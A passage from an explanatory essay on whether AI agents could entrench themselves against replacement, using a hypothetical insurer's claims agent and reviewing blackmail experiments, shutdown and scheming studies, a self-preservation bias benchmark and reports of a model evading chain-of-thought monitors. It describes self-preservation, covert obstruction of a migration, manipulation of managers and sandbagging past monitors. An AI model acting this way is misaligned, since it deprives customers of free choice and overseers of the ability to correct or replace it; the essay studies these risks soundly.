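A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems also fails the third condition for self-entrenchment, because the user assigned that goal. Commenters on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that instrumental convergence predicts the model's reasoning that it can't finish if somebody switches it off, and that developers will strengthen this reasoning by training models on longer tasks. Another replied that further instructions can override a goal that comes from instructions,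 whereas a goal that a model carried from one setting to another would be far more dangerous. The reply should reassure the insurer only if somebody writes the overriding instruction. A claims department might specify payment limits and never think to say what the agent should do if it learns about W.

The ambiguity explanation fits less well with one result from an Anthropic test set in a fictional company. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the only threat was replacement by a system with the same priorities. In their reasoning, some models cited self-preservation, and some questioned whether the new system had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mix of causes, including the models' distrust of the setup.

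### Tests closer to ordinary work

More recent studies find much less resistance in realistic conditions. In the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, probably *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* by Mia Hopman and colleagues. The research traced earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing, and the researchers said that companies almost never use such language in real prompts. Kahn's article is mainly about a separate study, in which models protected other models from shutdown.

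A follow-up, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026), tested ten models on office-like computer tasks. Each agent was given an official procedure but could also take a useful shortcut, which the rules prohibited in most versions of the tasks. The shortcuts included interfering with a scheduled shutdown and taking another team's budget. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

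How often models took the shortcut depended mainly on whether they could finish the task honestly. When they could, and the rules clearly prohibited the shortcut, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the honest route was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210. Describing the task as critical made no difference. This does not necessarily contradict the DeepMind finding about prompts that stress the goal, because Hopman and colleagues looked for covert scheming, while Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted shortcuts whether or not the agent hid them.

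When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task than if it did. This supports the basic idea of instrumental convergence, that systems choose some actions because those actions serve a goal. But the goal was usually the assigned one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. They found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

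*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a different approach, looking for self-preservation in logical inconsistencies between a model's decisions.

### What the experiments leave out

Resisting a shutdown is a single act that a researcher can score within minutes, whereas entrenchment would be slow and each step could pass for ordinary work. A test of the insurer's agent would have to run long enough for managers to begin trusting the agent and for other software to begin depending on its scripts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that their tasks had no live users and no long-running memory. The closest they came was a support-desk task in which the agent could leave hidden notes for its future sessions. That task and three others produced only 13 of the 86 cases.

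The experiments could overstate the danger, since some put models in contrived situations that a claims department would rarely create. They could also understate it, because an agent that complied with every shutdown request could still have spent the previous year making itself expensive to replace.

None of these studies documents a deployed system that raised a customer's removal costs for its own ends, and such a case would be hard to recognise. An engineer at the insurer who found 300 badly documented scripts would know that removing the agent had become more expensive, but not whether it would have written them differently if nobody could replace it.

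## How each responds when a customer tries to leave

The insurer would pay about the same to replace its 300 badly documented scripts whether or not anyone knew it was leaving. Other obstacles appear only once a customer starts to leave, or grow as the exit gets closer. An exit attempt is any step towards replacing or removing a system, from asking for advice to migrating data. Adaptivity is how far the obstacles change in response to a particular attempt. A vendor and a deployed AI system could both adapt, but they would have different information and means.

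### A model of adaptive obstacles

Suppose the insurer's engineers estimate that the move to W will take 100 days of work, and they can do 20 days of it each month. Let C be the remaining switching cost in days, w the migration work done each month, and r the work added each month in response to visible exit attempts. Then

C(next month) = C − w + r.

If r is 0, the move takes 5 months. If r is 8, C falls by only 12 days a month and the move takes 9 months. If r is 20, C doesn't fall at all and the move never ends.

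The delay grows faster as r approaches w. Raising r from 8 to 16 lengthens the move from 9 months to 25. The obstruction can succeed without matching the engineers' pace. If the board has approved only six months of work, the project will run out of time once r exceeds about 3 days a month. A larger team does more each month and also leaves fewer months in which work can be added. With w at 40 and r at 8, the insurer would finish the move in 4 months.

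The two-period model of vendor pricing used a fixed switching cost, which corresponds to r = 0. An exit fee or a private file format can make C very large from the start without being adaptive. The exit attempt also has to be visible, since nobody can respond to one they don't know about.

### What a vendor can do

Many vendors try to predict churn, the loss of customers, from changes in how they use a product. V might notice that the insurer is sending 30% fewer claims through the agent and that an administrator has downloaded the guide to exporting data. An account manager could then phone to offer a discount, offer free credits in exchange for a longer contract, or insist on a longer notice period at the next renewal. V could also make cancelling laborious.

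A discount reduces the gain from leaving without adding to C. W's improved offer would leave the insurer £300,000 better off over three years, after the switching cost. If V responds by cutting its price by £150,000 a year, the insurer gains £450,000 over the same period by staying, which is how competition should work. The insurer's agent normally couldn't make such an offer, because it doesn't set V's prices. It could only make leaving harder or make it look harder.

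### The Amazon Prime case

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it enrolled people in Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and video, without their consent and knowingly made it difficult to cancel. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic. According to the complaint, as Quartz reported, customers could join in one or two clicks, but cancelling took six clicks over four pages with fifteen options. The pages listed the benefits members would lose, offered them cheaper plans and invited them to decide later. The FTC also alleged that company policy required phone staff to send members to these pages, even though the staff could have processed the cancellation themselves.

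According to Vice, internal documents obtained by the news site Insider showed that cancellations fell 14% after Amazon introduced the process. Other changes at the time may have contributed. The FTC also alleged that executives slowed or rejected simpler versions because these would have reduced profits, the motive the economics of lock-in would predict.

Amazon settled in September 2025, just after the trial began. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to let members cancel easily by the same method they used to join. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or deferred cancellation had affected 35 million consumers. Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that Amazon had issued more than $845 million in refunds by September 2026.

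Amazon did not admit liability. It said it had already made the changes the settlement required, in some cases years earlier, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). No court decided whether the cancellation process was lawful. Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. But he found competing evidence on whether cancelling was "simple", as the law requires, and left that question open, according to Morton's *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (2025).

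The Amazon Prime settlement also took a stricter view of retention offers than the insurer's discount might suggest. According to Fox News' *Amazon Prime settlement could put money back in your pocket*, members who started to cancel and then accepted an offer to stay could qualify for a refund as people who had tried and failed to cancel, though some of them may have welcomed the offer.

Iliad was obstructive but not very adaptive. The complaint describes a standard sequence of pages rather than obstacles chosen for individual members. Amazon used the process from 2016 until revising it in April 2023, shortly before the lawsuit. In the model, Iliad increased C for everyone and left r close to zero.

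### What limits a vendor

Standard procedures are cheap because a company designs them once. Responding to each customer separately takes staff time, which Amazon had little reason to spend on a $14.99-a-month subscription. V has more reason to spend it on an insurer's contract, but its account manager may have fifty other customers. V can also measure how much the insurer uses its service, but it doesn't normally see the insurer's board minutes or migration plan.

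Legal exposure also limits how far a vendor can obstruct customers who try to leave. A vendor's staff discuss obstacles in emails and memos, and the FTC built much of its case against Amazon on such documents. Scrutiny can also change a vendor's behaviour before any ruling. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Amazon changed how people signed up for Prime through its video service after the agency demanded information in June 2022.

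Vendors can make AI features hard to remove without adapting them to individual users. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collected 90 examples of AI-related changes to the interfaces of 53 programs and apps. Snapchat, for instance, kept its AI assistant at the top of users' conversations and did not let them remove it. The company chose this design, which applied equally to people who had never thought of removing the assistant. The examples came from the researchers' own apps and an open call, so they don't show how common the practice is.

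### What a deployed system could do differently

The insurer's agent reads the claims department's email and documents as part of its job. If somebody saves the migration plan to a shared folder, the agent could read it within hours. It might learn that one engineer will run W's trial in the first two weeks of March, that the claims director supports the move, and that the finance director has doubts.

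The AI could act on this the same day, and each step it took would look like diligence. In early March it might refer hundreds of routine claims to that engineer for review. If this cut the engineer's time on the migration from 20 days a month to 12, each month would delay the move as much as adding 8 days of new work. It could also send the finance director a note on the cost of past data-transfer errors and, if that didn't persuade the director, raise privacy concerns with the legal team the following week.

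*Artificial Influence* (2023), a conceptual analysis, lists further advantages that an AI system could have over human persuaders. The system doesn't tire, it often costs less per conversation, and it can draft many replies and choose the one most likely to work. V's account manager can draft and compare replies only on a small scale.

The agent would have limits of its own. To change tactics after a failure, it would need a record of that failure, in its notes or elsewhere. Its actions would also leave logs that the insurer might read. It would lose its main advantage over V if the insurer kept the plan, and all discussion of it, somewhere the agent couldn't access.

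### How models reacted to news of their replacement

The closest experimental evidence comes from Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiments (2025), in which researchers gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model later that day and that he was having an affair. In most runs, several of the leading models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

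These models did much of what the insurer would have to worry about. They learned from ordinary messages that they were going to be removed, acted before the deadline, and used a fact about the one person arranging the removal. The experiments did not test whether a model would try something else over the following weeks if its first attempt failed.

Critics object that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had placed a damaging secret next to the news of the replacement and left the model few other ways to prevent it, so the model might have treated blackmail as the expected next step in a story. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The later studies described above support the objection, since they found much less resistance from newer models in realistic conditions.

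The experiments are therefore good evidence that some 2025 models could connect news of their replacement with a way to stop it, but weak evidence that a current model would do so in a claims department. Blackmail is also unusually blatant. A model trained never to threaten anyone might still refer too many claims to a busy engineer, and low rates of blackmail don't rule that out.

### Persuasion

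Most of the subtler tactics depend on changing a manager's mind. The best evidence on whether AI systems can do this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

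The debaters moved participants by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it, even though the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

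The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate. A claims director who asked the agent about the risks of migration might get thirty plausible reasons to delay and have trouble spotting the bad ones.

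Tailoring the reasons to that director might not make them much more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but another that found only small effects.

The effect would probably be smaller at the insurer. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about public policy, and the AI's advantage was smaller among those who already knew more about the issue. A claims director knows the department, and W's sales staff would be arguing the other side. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. But a migration decision might take only a week, and an agent that works with the director every day could repeat its case. The researchers leave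 open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

The experiments also give no reason to think that an agent would try to talk a manager out of leaving without being told to, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade. They do show that an agent that tried might well succeed.

### Overruns and retention agents

A migration that keeps getting longer is weak evidence of obstruction, because ordinary migrations overrun too. Suppose the insurer's engineers missed some connections, and the move needed 172 days of work from the start. At 20 days of work a month, it would take 9 months, the same as a 100-day move with r at 8. If the engineers found the extra work a little at a time, their monthly progress reports would also look the same.

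Such surprises are likely with AI agents. "We're just not even sure what we need to migrate," the Gartner analyst Kjell Carlsson told IT Brew. In *Your AI Vendor Could Disappear Tomorrow*, Misner (2026) describes US agencies and contractors struggling to replace Claude after a Pentagon ban because they had built their work around one model's quirks. He doesn't attribute the difficulty to resistance by the model. Good records reduce the uncertainty. Kimberly Bloomston of the software company 6sense told IT Brew that her company keeps a bank of tests for its agents, so it can check a new model against known results. With a similar bank, the insurer could estimate C more accurately before starting, and an unexpected increase would then be more informative.

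Even clear evidence of adaptation would not show whose goal it served. V could run its own retention agent, an AI system instructed to keep customers, much as some companion apps answer a user's goodbye with a plea to stay. Such an agent would not be limited by staff time. If V built it into the claims agent, it would also have access to the insurer's internal information. It could read the plan on Monday, burden the engineer in March and write to the finance director, all to protect V's revenue.

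V would still face legal exposure, because it would have had to write the instructions or train the behaviour, and either could leave records that a regulator might demand. The insurer wouldn't have those records. If an obstacle appeared hours after the plan did and changed when the plan changed, an honest overrun or a standard cancellation procedure would be a less likely explanation, but the obstacle would fit V's retention agent and a self-entrenching one equally well.

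## What it would mean for an AI system to aim at being kept

The insurer could tell V's retention agent from a self-entrenching one only with evidence of intent. Courts can demand emails and testimony to establish a company's intent. Anyone studying an AI system has to infer its reasons from how it behaves under different conditions, what it writes while it works, and what happens inside its network.

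### How a company's intent comes to light

The game developer Epic Games (2021) gathered internal documents and testimony for its antitrust case against Apple. The best-known evidence concerns iMessage, Apple's messaging service for its own devices. Eddy Cue, who ran Apple's internet services, testified that Apple had decided against an Android version as early as 2013 (9to5Google, 2021). Craig Federighi, the software chief, objected that an Android version would remove an obstacle to iPhone families giving their children Android phones. In 2016 a former employee wrote that iMessage was the hardest app to lose when giving up Apple devices and "amounts to serious lock-in". Phil Schiller, the former head of marketing, replied that "moving iMessage to Android will hurt us more than help us" (SiliconANGLE, 2021).

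AppleInsider's *Apple kept iMessage off Android to lock users in to iOS* reports that Cue also said Apple could have made an Android version that worked with Apple's own devices. This undercuts the innocent explanation that the obstacle was technical. Epic's filing also quotes a January 2008 exchange that links a contract term to its purpose. An Apple employee warned that developers could easily sell extra game levels outside Apple's store, and the executive Greg Joswiak replied, "we'll have to make sure our terms don't allow this".

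Even evidence this direct needs interpretation. Epic chose which emails to quote, and Apple's executives didn't all agree. 9to5Google reported that Cue wanted to make iMessage for Android an official project to keep Google from controlling messaging, while Federighi doubted that a marginally better app would persuade people to switch.

Proof of a motive doesn't settle whether the conduct was lawful. Apple won on nine of Epic's ten claims, according to the lawyer Ankur Kapoor. The US Justice Department has since cited Schiller's email in an antitrust suit against Apple, according to Business Insider's *Read the 4 emails from Steve Jobs, Tim Cook, and Apple execs*. Apple replied that the government misunderstands its restrictions on iMessage, and they were still arguing over the exchange of evidence in February 2026, according to Law360's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. APPLE INC*.

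### Written reasoning and internal activity

An AI system's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, is its closest equivalent to an internal memo. A model that planned to inflate a cost estimate might write the plan there, and developers run monitors that look for such passages. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this check valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

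Written reasoning became weaker evidence with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors. Forkast reports that one measure of the model's control over its reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Forkast calls this an improvement, but it makes the reasoning less useful as evidence. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as acknowledging a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow its reasoning.

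These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something, so they don't show that Astra conceals its reasons in ordinary work. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages encoded in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra respects safety restrictions better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the monitors that raised those flags relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

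Astra uses a looped architecture, which repeats computation inside the network before the model writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other developers copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

If the insurer's agent wrote that it should exaggerate the cost of migration so that the claims director would drop W, the insurer would still have good reason to investigate. But the absence of such a passage is now weaker evidence about the agent than it would have been a year ago.

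Evidence from inside the network is harder to obtain and interpret. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that a language model trained only on board game transcripts had learned to represent the state of the board. Researchers might similarly look for an agent's representation of its own replacement. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a system's concepts may differ from people's, so planning to influence someone might not look like planning to an outside observer. They also note that even an insider with full access to a model may lack an accepted method for demonstrating manipulation.

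### A definition of intention

Behaviour is often the most accessible evidence of intention, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to infer one from the other. It says that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, but she would no longer want to if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

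The definition separates goals from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he still would if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would reach it.

In the earlier example of an agent that protects its past settlements, obstructing the move to W cuts the chance of removal from 50% to 30%. If nobody discovers the obstruction, an average of 90.5% of settlements stand, compared with 87.5% if the agent gives honest advice. Let U be the percentage that stand, and suppose somebody guaranteed that honest advice would also leave only a 30% chance of removal. Then

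U(honest advice, with the guarantee) = 90.5 = U(obstruction).

Obstruction would have lost its advantage, so the agent intended to lower its chance of removal. Staying in place is only a means of protecting the settlements, but on this definition an agent intends the means as well as the end. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that intentionally resists being switched off before it has fetched coffee.

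An outsider rarely knows an agent's goal well enough to make this calculation. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which researchers fix the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent had learned to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although nobody could have known that from watching it succeed in training.

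The test for the insurer is whether the agent would still advise against moving if its place were secure. Suppose migration would cost £1.5 million, but the agent puts it at £2 million while the board is still deciding. Had the insurer already signed with V for another three years and wanted the figure only for its records, the true cost would be the same. If the agent then said £1.5 million, keeping its place would probably have been part of the reason for the higher figure. If it still said £2 million, it might simply be bad at estimating.

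A change in behaviour can also have a cause other than intent. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The extra sentence may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it put more weight on avoiding harm. A naive reading of the test would conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Telling the insurer's agent about the signed contract could likewise change its answer by suggesting that a rough figure would be enough.

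The test can also miss an intention when an agent has several reasons. An agent that wanted both to spare the insurer a costly mistake and to keep its place might still advise against the move once its place was secure. The full definition handles this by guaranteeing several outcomes together and finding the smallest set that makes the alternative as good. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every such set is infeasible in practice. The behavioural version is also certain to match the agent's real reasons only if the agent always chooses the best available option and switches only when it gains by switching. They consider it unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

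Even a perfect test result would show only that the agent acts as it does because this makes removal harder, not that the goal is its own. A retention agent working for V would also have no reason to inflate the estimate once the contract was signed.

### Four dimensions of manipulation

An inflated estimate would be a form of manipulation, and intent is only one of the dimensions by which Carroll and colleagues characterise that:

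- **Incentive:** the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** in behaving this way, the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** on one proposed definition, the person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

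Incentive, intent, covertness and harm do not always occur together. If V trained its model on contract renewals, the model would have an incentive to discourage migration but might never learn to act on it. Exaggerating an estimate by £500,000 would be covert if the claims director thought the figure was honest, and harmful if it led the insurer to reject W's improved offer, which would have left the insurer £300,000 better off. An estimate that was too high by accident could do the same harm.

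Manipulation does not require lies. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes. The agent's note to the finance director about past data-transfer errors could be entirely accurate and still be part of an attempt to stop the migration.

Researchers disagree about which dimensions a definition of AI manipulation should include. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives intent a larger role, because the Act's proposed ban applied to manipulative techniques used "purposefully". It argues that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but can mislead. Carroll and colleagues say that there is no agreed way to measure intent, but that a definition without it would count a harmful act that a system tried once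 at random during training as manipulation.

### A benchmark that reverses the roles

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, which Matteo Migliarini and colleagues published in April 2026, tests whether models prefer to stay in place without asking them about their motives. Each model considers the same proposed upgrade twice. One prompt describes the model as the deployed system, which a company might replace, and the other describes it as the candidate that would take over. Both prompts give the same test scores for the two systems, and the candidate always scores higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points. A model that decided on the scores alone would make the same recommendation in both roles.

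The model's two answers can combine in four ways. The table gives the results for three models:

| Advice as the deployed system | Advice as the candidate | Outcome | Grok 4 Fast | gpt-oss-20b | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Replace | Upgrade consensus | 22.8% | 41.4% | 66.3% |
| Keep | Keep | Legacy consensus | 0.2% | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| Keep | Replace | Self-preservation | 77.0% | 54.8% | 3.7% |
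| Replace | Keep | Self-deprecation | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.7% |

The self-preservation rate (SPR) is the share of scenarios in which a model favours itself in both roles:

SPR = (1/N) × Σ 1[keep as deployed, and replace as candidate],

where N is the number of scenarios and the bracketed term counts 1 when both answers match and 0 otherwise. A model that tossed a coin each time would score 25%. It would also fall into each of the other outcomes 25% of the time, so Grok's results are clearly not random.

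Migliarini and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios. The headline rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning, and 13 models had rates above 40%. General ability didn't predict the rate. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3% although it did best on a hard science test, while its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.1, had a rate of 20.3%. These models are at least a generation behind Astra, so the rates may not hold for current models.

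The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than 2 points better, which left the most room for argument. In one example, a model in the deployed role acknowledged in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests. It then wrote, "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention." The prompt had mentioned none of these. In the candidate role, biased models dismissed such costs as negligible.

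Real upgrades have switching costs, so some reluctance is reasonable. As a control, Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to compare the two systems as a judge with no stake in the choice. In this role, models often preferred to keep the old system when the gap was small, but favored the new one as the gap grew. On a scale from −1 (always disagrees) to +1 (always agrees), Qwen3-30B-Instruct's agreement with the judge was +0.73 when it answered as the candidate and −0.36 when it answered as the deployed system. They conclude that most of the inconsistency comes from models resisting replacement when they are in the deployed role.

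### What changes the score

More reasoning generally reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 37.9% at its highest. Turning reasoning on lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B from 85.6% to 41.6%.

The researchers also varied the prompt for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one with extended reasoning and one without:

| Added to the prompt | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
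|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| Put the company's utility before your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Describing the successor as a continuation of the deployed model made both versions accept it more often. But the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs, so its smaller changes could be noise. An explicit instruction to accept replacement had the largest effect, much as clearer instructions did in the shutdown experiments.

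The bias persisted in a security variant, where the prompt described the deployed model as more likely to produce malicious or vulnerable code and the candidate as equally capable but safer. Six models scored between 30.8% and 78.4%. Three scored higher than on the ordinary benchmark and three lower, so the added danger did not consistently reduce the bias.

In a more realistic version, models judged real rivals by published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, even though Claude had the stronger results. GPT-5.1 also favoured GPT-5.2 over outside challengers. If the insurer's agent behaved this way, it would accept V's upgrade and resist W's model, which would benefit V. Migliarini and colleagues treat this preference as distinct from self-preservation and can't tell whether it came from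 deliberate tuning or from what models had learned about product families.

### What a high or low score could mean

The benchmark records what models recommend, but Migliarini and colleagues say that it doesn't capture the models' underlying motivations. A model might favour itself because it is playing the part the prompt gave it. If a prompt casts a model as the company's current system and asks whether management should keep using it, the model could take that as an invitation to argue for being kept. A model that argued for whichever side it was given would score close to 100% even if it had no goal that lasted from one conversation to the next. Telling models to accept replacement had a large effect, which fits this explanation, although 32.1% is still a high rate for models given that instruction.

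The neutral control does little to rule out role-playing, which would produce much the same pattern as a preference for staying in place. Because the candidate always has the better scores, a model arguing for the candidate would tend to agree with a neutral judge, however partisan the model was. Its partisanship would put it at odds with the evidence only in the deployed role.

The benchmark also differs from Ward and colleagues' test because it changes which system the model is supposed to be but never makes the model's place secure. Even if role-playing explained every result, the insurer could still get bad advice. An agent whose instructions call it "our claims system" might defend its position simply because it has that role.

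A low score can also be misleading. In the realistic version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including some with weaker test results, in 51–100% of trials. Its 3.5% score may partly reflect deference rather than good judgement. An agent like this wouldn't entrench itself, but it might advise the insurer to buy a worse product.

Some models also suspected that they were being tested, which could have led them to hide the bias. To check, the researchers altered the internal activity associated with this suspicion in two models. Suppressing the suspicion should have raised the rates if it had been reducing the bias, but one model's rate barely changed, from 56.7% to 56.2%, and the other's fell. The researchers couldn't run this check on Claude Haiku 4.5, which also had a low rate and often mentioned a conflict of interest in its answers. They warn developers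 not to train models to lower the score, because this could hide the behaviour without removing its cause.

### Whether intent matters

Some researchers regard intent as a distraction, because AI systems can come to retain customers without aiming at anything. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, and half of their agents happen to document their scripts badly. Bad documentation makes leaving harder, so 10% of those customers leave each year, compared with 20% of the others. After five years, about 295 customers with badly documented scripts remain, and 164 with clear ones. If the vendor then trains its next model on records from its remaining customers, nearly two-thirds of the records will come from badly documented deployments. The new model may document its work worse than the old one, even though neither the agents nor the vendor's staff intended this.

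Carroll and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see on sites such as YouTube. A company may train each version only on short-term measures such as clicks. But as it retrains and adjusts the system, it may keep whatever earns the most, and that could favour long-term manipulation. On this view, a regulator should look at the effects on customers. Some law already works this way. Carroll and colleagues note that proving market manipulation in finance requires evidence of intent in the United States but not in Britain.

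A system with an aim will look for new means when somebody blocks the old ones. In one of Ward and colleagues' demonstrations, GPT-4 had the goal of making a user say "banana". When the user suggested an apple for breakfast, it praised the choice and then hinted at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. When the user said "banana" unprompted, it stopped hinting. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a study in which AI agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful decisions without being told which tactics to use.

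Suppose the insurer introduces a documentation standard that removes the £90,000 unclear scripts had added to the cost of leaving. If the poor documentation resulted only from selection, that saving should last at least until V releases another model. An agent that aimed to stay might start inflating its cost estimates the same week. The insurer would then have to keep finding and blocking new obstacles, or remove whatever part of the system carried the aim.

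Selection can also produce new ways of keeping customers, but it usually needs many customers and several rounds of training to do so. It could even produce a system that aims at being kept, if agents that planned ahead kept more customers than agents that didn't, so both explanations could apply to the same system.

Both sides are right about different decisions. Intent makes no difference to what the insurer must pay to leave today, but it affects how long a remedy will work. There is still little evidence that a deployed system would behave as the second side fears. GPT-4 was pursuing a goal that researchers had given it, and the blackmail experiments covered only a model's first attempt to avoid replacement.

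## What survives a change of vendor

Once the insurer has moved to W, V can no longer charge it for staying, so vendor lock-in has ended by definition. The old AI system could still affect how the claims department works. W might sell the same model, import what the old agent wrote, or use a model that learned from the old one's outputs. W's model might also be unrelated to the old one and behave the same way.

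### The same model from another seller

If vendors V and W sell the same model, the insurer's move from V to W doesn't change the trained parameters. Any tendency to exaggerate migration costs that the model picked up in training would reach W's customers too.

The model clearly persists in this case, but its behaviour is less certain to, because each vendor can add its own tools, filters and system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request). The insurer can ask W which model it sells, but won't learn from the answer whether that model has a goal of its own. If it did have one, changing vendor would not remove it.

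### What the old system wrote

The insurer's export would probably include the agent's notes and its 300 scripts. Suppose one note advises against reopening any claim settled before June, because claimants complain. W's agent might follow that advice even though its model comes from another developer and nobody at the insurer remembers approving the rule.

There is good evidence that files of this type can influence a model. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a study of how AI agents treat one another, used two agent programs, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, that automatically give the model the contents of a designated memory file. In related experiments, models treated another AI agent differently depending on what a file said about their past dealings. But researchers wrote those files for the experiments, so the results don't show how strongly one vendor's agent would respond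 to notes that another vendor's agent had written during ordinary work.

Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that whoever holds the fuller record of a relationship gains power over the other side, even without misusing it. People forget most of their conversations unless they make an effort to remember them, while AI systems keep records unless somebody designs them to forget. The paper's examples include a customer who disputes a decision but has no copy of the old conversations that the provider cites. The paper is conceptual and mostly concerns consumers, but the insurer has a similar problem. Thirty-four of its forty claims handlers have left, so the agent's notes may be the only remaining account of why the department follows a rule.

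The influence of old notes should fade as W's agent replaces them. If it replaced 5% of the remaining notes each month, the share left after *t* months would be

S(t) = 0.95^t,

which is 54% after one year and 29% after two. However, an agent that relies on the old notes may copy their rules into the new ones. The advice against reopening claims could then outlast the file it came from.

### Training on the old model's outputs

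W might also train its model on the old agent's letters, decisions and code. Visible habits can pass to the new model this way, no matter who developed it. For instance, if W used the 300 scripts as examples of good work, its model could learn to document code badly.

More surprisingly, a model can pick up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*, with an experiment that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated:

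1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
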